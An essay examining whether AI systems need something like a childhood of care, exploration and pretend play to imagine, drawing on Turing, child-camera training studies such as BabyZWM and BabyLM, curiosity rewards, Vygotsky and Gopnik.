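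Turing's simplest child machine learns from rewards and punishments. A punishment makes it less likely to repeat whatever it did just before, and a reward makes it more likely. This doesn't require the machine to feel anything. But Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching, because they carry so little information. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no". Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so it takes nearly five answers to settle one letter out of 26. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters, so a child who knew nothing about English would need about 127 answers to work it out.

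The teacher therefore also needs what Turing called "unemotional" channels, such as a language for stating facts and giving orders. Companies now train language models in a way that largely fits this argument. A model first learns to predict text, so it can learn from its mistakes on every word it reads, and it later learns from people's ratings of its answers.

Turing says almost nothing about the "other experience". He doesn't mention play or affection, and he mentions other children only to say that they would make fun of the machine at school. He cites Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to show that education needs only some means of two-way communication. He leaves out her teacher, Anne Sullivan, who lived with her for most of her life. This omission matters if care and play give a child something that lessons can't.

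### Cog, Kismet and iCub

Turing thought one way to start might be to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy, then point things out and name them. In 1993 Rodney Brooks, who had argued that the world is its own best model, began building a robot called Cog with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cog had a head, a torso and arms, and Brooks hoped it would learn as an infant does, by handling things and dealing with people. For example, it learned from its own misses how to point at objects it saw.

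Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, a robot head from the same laboratory, came closer to the affection that Turing left out. It had large eyes and a mobile face that looked interested when people played with it and unhappy when they overwhelmed it. People talked to Kismet as they would to a baby, but it learned little from them. European researchers later developed iCub, a robot the size of a small child, and used it to study skills such as reaching and grasping. These robots learned to connect what they saw with how they moved, but each learned the skills its researchers had chosen, and none went on to develop pretend play.

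### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

More recently, researchers have given machines a child's experience without a child's body. In the SAYCam project, three young children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports a total of 194 hours of recordings from one of them, known as S, made when S was between 6 and 30 months old.

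In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of S's recordings, about six days of waking life. The network received still images from the video together with what people were saying at the time. Training made the representations of an image and its accompanying words more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) credits this work with pioneering the use of a child's own recordings to train models that connect sight and language.

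Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. This is impressive for so little data, and the learning resembles Turing's idea of pointing and naming. The result shows that a general learning method can pick up some word meanings without built-in knowledge of what words are likely to mean. But the network only matched words to pictures it was given. The task never required it to represent anything absent, so it acquired none of the four abilities that people call imagination.

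### A child's ration of words

In the BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) equates the larger amount with everything an English-speaking child hears up to about the age of 12. Large commercial models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). That is at least 10,000 times the larger BabyLM limit.

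The comparison with a child is loose. The contest's text includes conversations with children and television subtitles, but also simplified Wikipedia articles, and *BabyBabelLM* (2025) classifies only 39% of the first edition's text as language a child would plausibly encounter. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may go through the text ten times, whereas a child hears a sentence once unless somebody repeats it.

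Even so, the models learn a good deal of grammar. The BLiMP test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. GPT-BERT, Charpentier and Samuel's winning model in the 2024 contest, did so for about 86% of the pairs after training on 100 million words. It scored only about 58% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge of how the world works, where guessing would give 50%.

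The second score is more relevant to imagination. Children work out what pretend tea does from what they know about real tea, and a model that can barely predict what follows in ordinary situations is unlikely to predict what would follow in an invented one. So the number of words a child encounters may be enough for learning much of grammar but not for learning to reason about imagined situations, at least with the methods that entrants have tried. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth contest, which adds Dutch and Chinese.

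### Moving a cup that stays where it is

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University studied sight instead of language. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, they trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, aged from about five months to five years. At ten waking hours a day, this is roughly three months of experience.

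BabyZWM learns from pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. It sees the whole of the first frame, f₁, but only a random tenth of the second, f₂, and has to fill in the rest. Training reduces the average squared difference between its guess and the real second frame:

f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂), with Ψ chosen to minimise the average of ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²

The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the visible tenth of the second frame is useful mainly for showing how things have moved. The network therefore learns to treat a few small patches as evidence of motion.

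The researchers can then use those patches to ask about motions that never happened. Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a table. They shift one small patch of the cup to the right, as if the cup had begun to slide, and have the network predict the rest of the scene. In its prediction, the whole cup moves and the table stays still. The researchers can tell which parts of the picture belong to the cup by comparing this prediction with the one the network makes without the shifted patch, even though nobody trained the network to find objects.

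A smaller version of BabyZWM was right 94% of the time about which of two points was further away, judging from two views like those of a person's two eyes. Its outlines of objects overlapped the correct ones by about 50% on average. BabyZWM rivalled some systems that had learned from large collections of labelled pictures, though the best one did better. It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a physics test, such as predicting whether a stacked object moves when a hand moves the one beneath it. The test is fairly lenient, because the network sees where the hand ends up and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture.

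The network performed about as well on most tasks when it learned from only 132 hours of one child's recordings, even with a single pass through them in order of the child's age. So pooling many childhoods doesn't fully explain its success.

BabyZWM's prediction of the sliding cup is a small simulation of how the scene in the photograph would look if the cup moved. But the model predicts less than half a second ahead, and its predictions blur when several things might happen. It doesn't learn the names of things, and its design gives it no way to remember an object that has gone out of sight. The researchers also choose which hypothetical changes the model simulates, whereas Dreamer's actor chooses the actions it tries in imagination.

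BabyZWM also began with some of Turing's notebook already filled in. Aw and colleagues gave it its learning method and short programs for extracting answers from its predictions, and they suggest that evolution may have given children something similar. The network did substantially worse when they changed the learning method to hide equal parts of both frames. BabyZWM is good evidence that a child can learn about objects from what she sees without being born knowing about them, but it provides no evidence that she could do so with hardly any built-in structure.

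### Does a machine need someone to look after it?

BabyZWM was trained on what children saw, but nobody comforted it or played with it. According to the developmental hypothesis, this matters because care makes it safe for a child to explore, exploring teaches her what causes what, and playing with other people teaches her to pretend.

Gopnik argues for the importance of care in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. A child who doesn't have to worry about her next meal can try things that may not work, so Gopnik expects good care to make children more varied, much as a wider range of plants can grow in a sheltered garden. She gives the example of her own family, in which six children with the same parents turned out very differently.

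There is also experimental evidence that care affects intelligence. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned young children in Romanian institutions to move to foster families or stay where they were. At four and a half, the fostered children scored about eight points higher on IQ tests. But foster parents also talk to children and give them toys, so the experiment doesn't show that affection raised the scores by making exploration feel safe.

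*Love*, a 2015 Edge essay, applies the idea to machines. The animals that can process the most information, such as whales, elephants and humans, are mammals whose young spend years learning by trial and error. The young can do this only because older animals look after them, and love gives them the confidence to collect data. The essay concludes that "to make machines think we will have to give them love", and that we will have to let them explore by themselves and do weird things.

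Octopuses are a problem for the general claim, because they solve puzzles and open jars even though their mothers die around the time the eggs hatch. The analogy with machines is also weak. Love does at least two things for a young mammal, because it protects her from harm and gives her the confidence to use that protection. Engineers can protect an agent without love by letting it practise in a simulator, where falling into lava does no damage. The agent has no fear to overcome, so it doesn't need confidence, and it would need someone to trust only if it could be afraid. Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine, and engineers can make an agent explore more by changing a number.

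### The avocado and the television

Gopnik says children explore much as scientists do. She has a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over, and gets almost none of it into his mouth. He is finding out what a spoon can do to an avocado. With 100 million dollars for research, Gopnik would use recordings from babies' head cameras to study what each child does and what happens just before and after. She expects their behaviour to be much more systematic than it looks.

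The nearest counterpart in machine training is a curiosity reward. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave an agent a bonus whenever the result of its action differed from what it had predicted. With no other reward, the agent learned to get through part of a Super Mario level. But this kind of reward works poorly when something is random. When other researchers put a television with constantly changing pictures in a maze, their curiosity-driven agent tended to stay and watch it because it could never predict the next picture.

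A two-year-old may also stare at a television, but Gopnik thinks that children do more than seek surprises. When something unexpected happens, they try to explain it or make it happen again. Engineers can imitate part of this by rewarding an agent for improving its predictions instead of for being wrong. The agent then soon stops watching the television, because the pictures never get easier to predict. The analogy with children works better for curiosity than for care, since a curious agent does act in order to learn. But it doesn't normally form a question about the avocado and then think of a way to answer it.

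BabyZWM also shows that a system can learn some simple physics without exploring. It never moved anything, but it learned from recordings of children and their parents moving things. In a sense it used the exploration of the child who wore the camera, who had decided where to look and what to pick up. Similarly, it relied on the care of adults, who had made the child's surroundings safe enough to crawl around in.

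A child's visual experience was enough for the network to learn these things, but it wasn't necessary. Aw and colleagues also trained versions on internet videos, which are much more varied, and these performed somewhat better than BabyZWM.

### Vygotsky's stick

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) gave the best-known argument that children learn to imagine by playing. A very young child, he thought, can't separate the idea of a horse from the horses she sees. Galloping about on a stick helps her separate them, because she acts towards the stick as she would towards a horse. Later she can think about a horse while sitting still, without the stick. On this view, imagination in older children is play without the outward actions.

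Vygotsky also held that children first use their higher mental abilities with other people and only later by themselves. For example, at a pretend tea party, a father says "careful, it's hot", and his daughter blows on an empty cup. At first he keeps the game consistent, but after many such games she can do that herself. On Leslie's account, by contrast, the father gives his daughter something to pretend about but doesn't teach her how to pretend.

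Kanzi's case fits both accounts, because he grew up playing with humans and nobody has given the same test to a bonobo who didn't. The review by Lillard and colleagues doesn't show which account is right either, because it didn't test whether shared play creates the ability to pretend.

Human feedback may be the closest thing in machine training to the father's help. People compare two of a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The correction comes from other people, as in Vygotsky's account. But the people comparing answers only judge them, while the father joins in his daughter's game. Father and daughter can both see that the cup is empty, and the game depends on both of them treating it as full.

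A language model can also join in a game directly. If a user says that a pebble is a loaf of bread and asks what it costs, the model can answer as the baker. But the model could do this before it ever played with anyone, because it seems to have learned from the many stories and records of other people's make-believe in its training text.

Researchers could use BabyLM to test whether those records matter with little compute. They could remove the stories and pretend games from the training text, replace them with the same number of words of literal conversation, and train a second model on the result. They could then prompt both models with a pretend game in which an empty cup is full of tea and someone knocks it over. A version of Vygotsky's claim would gain support for machines if the model trained on the original text answered that the table was wet in the game and dry in reality, and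 the second model did not. For the test to work, both models would need to predict the results of ordinary spills better than GPT-BERT's score suggests they can.

### Gopnik's library

Gopnik doesn't think language models are on the way to becoming children. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, she calls them "cultural technologies", like writing, libraries and internet search engines, which give people access to what others have created. Asking whether you know more than a language model is like asking whether you know more than the library at Berkeley. The library contains more information, but we don't think of it as knowing that information.

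She also compares the models to the soup in an old folktale, in which travellers promise to make soup from stones and the villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken until it tastes good. According to the John Templeton Foundation's account of a talk she gave in Los Angeles, the people who wrote the training text supply most of the ingredients, and others add more by labelling data and rating answers.

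In their interview, Cowen objects that this picture leaves out models that reason. He says he can write a new economics problem and the model will solve it better than most economists. Gopnik replies that such models have learned patterns of reasoning from text, the way a child learns a formula in multiplication class, and apply them to new cases. She would be more impressed if a model designed an experiment and discovered something about the world that nobody around it knew.

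Cowen has the stronger argument about reasoning. People also learn patterns of reasoning from others, and we still say that a student who uses one on a new problem has solved it, which a library can't do. Gopnik's examples of what models get wrong also become outdated quickly as new models are released. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, she describes a four-year-old who decided that a clock was at the top of a tower so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3 gave the much less interesting answer that the clock was there to tell the time.

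Gopnik's better argument is about where a mind gets its evidence. A baby who thinks a cup will stay in the air when she lets go finds out she is wrong when it falls. A language model learns to continue text and then to give answers people like, so its training never directly checks what it says against the world. Gopnik thinks this is why models still make things up.

At the Los Angeles event she also said she would change her mind if a system went out by itself, explored "the actual external world", and changed what it thought because of what it found. Her column adds that children build abstract theories of physics and of other people's minds, which let them make predictions about situations they have never met. Together, these are roughly her requirements for a digital child. Some systems already meet part of them, though none of these systems decides for itself what is worth investigating,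 as a two-year-old does. DreamerV3 tries things out and revises its world model when it is wrong, but only in a game and for rewards that its designers chose. Robots that improve a world model by practising on real objects come closer. A language model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different repair also learns from something other than text by people, but it may not retain what it learned in the next conversation.

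### Product or progeny

Engineers often call training "raising" a model. The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn examines this language in "We Did Our Best!", an essay introduced by The New York Review of Books' *Against AI* (2026). She recalls that many of the AI researchers she came across while writing a book seemed confused about the difference between a product and a child. Some women in the field confessed to maternal impulses towards their machines. Her example is Fei-Fei Li, who said in a 2015 talk, in front of an enormous photograph of her son, that her breakthrough in computer vision came from the insight that nobody tells a child how to see.

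Li's case shows how the comparison with a child can mislead, because it inspired her work but doesn't describe how the machine learned. Her breakthrough relied on ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures that people had sorted into named categories. No child learns to see from labelled pictures, and Aw and colleagues describe such collections as "highly non-natural".

It also misdescribes the relationship. Gopnik defines care as giving someone the resources to achieve their own goals. A company gives a model goals that suit the company, sells access to it and withdraws it when a better one is ready. Nobody would call it care if parents treated a child this way. The essay *Love* acknowledges the difficulty when it says that thinking machines would have to be wild and follow their own will, but few companies would want to sell such a machine.

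The writer Ted Chiang took the metaphor literally in his novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), in which people spend years bringing up digital creatures. In Human Centered's *Developing AI Like Raising Kids*, he and Gopnik discuss whether we should care for machines as we do for children. If imagination required an upbringing, someone would have to give up years of her life to raise the machine, though engineers could then copy it, which parents can't do with a child.

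According to a summary of O'Gieblyn's essay, *The Reversed Parent-Child Dynamic Between AI Creators and Their Machines*, metaphors of parenting have shaped how people understand AI, but lately the machine is taking the parent's role. For example, a man who asks a chatbot whether he should apologise to his sister, and then does as it says, treats it as the one with experience of life, though it has had no childhood.

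### Imagining without a childhood

The developmental hypothesis has to explain why some AI systems do well without caregivers or pretend play. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 beat the average person at puzzles meant to require mental imagery, and DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising in imagined futures.

A defender of the hypothesis can say that language models may have inherited the results of care and play without going through either, because the people who wrote their training text had all been children. That is plausible for Gemini and GPT-5, but it doesn't explain DreamerV3, which learned without any human examples. DreamerV3 explored a great deal, so it supports the claim that exploring helps to build a model of what causes what, but it counts strongly against the claim that simulation requires care or shared play.

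The defender could also fall back on the claim that care and play may be what let children learn from far less experience than most machines need. BabyZWM weakens this reply too, at least for simple physics, because a better learning method let it do well with a child's amount of video and without care or play. The question remains open for language and supposition, because nobody has yet shown that a model can reason well from an invented premise after reading only as many words as a child hears.

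So childhood can be necessary only for a particular kind of imagination, if it is necessary at all. The best candidate is the kind in which one knows one is pretending. DreamerV3 lacks this knowledge, and so does BabyZWM, which can't tell a shifted patch from a real movement. A child may learn it at pretend tea parties, from the exaggerated voice and knowing smile of the person pouring the tea.

### Looking for the blanket

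Childhood might still affect whether someone cares about what they imagine. Suppose a four-year-old is about to push past her little brother at the top of the stairs, but she pictures him falling and stops. A machine might predict the fall more accurately, but the prediction would not stop it unless something had led it to treat the fall as bad.

In *Computers that want things*, Meek (2025) makes a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Meek is a very weak player, but he and Lee both want to play, whereas AlphaGo played only because people told it to. He argues that a machine with general intelligence would need something like imagination and conscience, which it couldn't have without motivation.

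The girl may have learned to mind about falls because somebody picked her up whenever she fell. The effect of that care is hard to separate from what she was born with. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that most 18-month-olds would help a stranger pick up something he had dropped, even without a reward. This suggests that concern comes early and easily, but those children had already received 18 months of care. Many people who were badly neglected as children grow up to be kind, so good care can't be strictly necessary.

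Engineers could make the fall count as bad without giving the machine a childhood, by attaching a large penalty to any predicted injury. That would probably keep the boy safe on the stairs. But a list of penalties covers only the harms that somebody thought of. No engineer would have listed the loss of a blue blanket, but the girl knows that her brother minds that more than a grazed knee.

She knows this because she lives with him, not because she is a child. An au pair who joined the family at 24 would learn about the blanket within a month, and a household robot with a good memory might too. Such a machine needs a shared history, which can begin at any age. But the au pair arrives already disposed to care about a small boy she has never met, perhaps partly because of how she was raised.

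That disposition affects what the au pair imagines as well as how she responds to it. On the way to the airport, she may, without being asked, picture the boy at bedtime in a strange hotel and check whether his blanket is in the bag. DreamerV3 imagines when its training program runs the next batch, and BabyZWM when a researcher shifts a patch. Researchers could test whether a robot without a childhood could be more like the au pair by letting it live with the family for a month, leaving the blanket behind the sofa on the morning of the trip, and seeing whether the robot looks for it before the boy cries.
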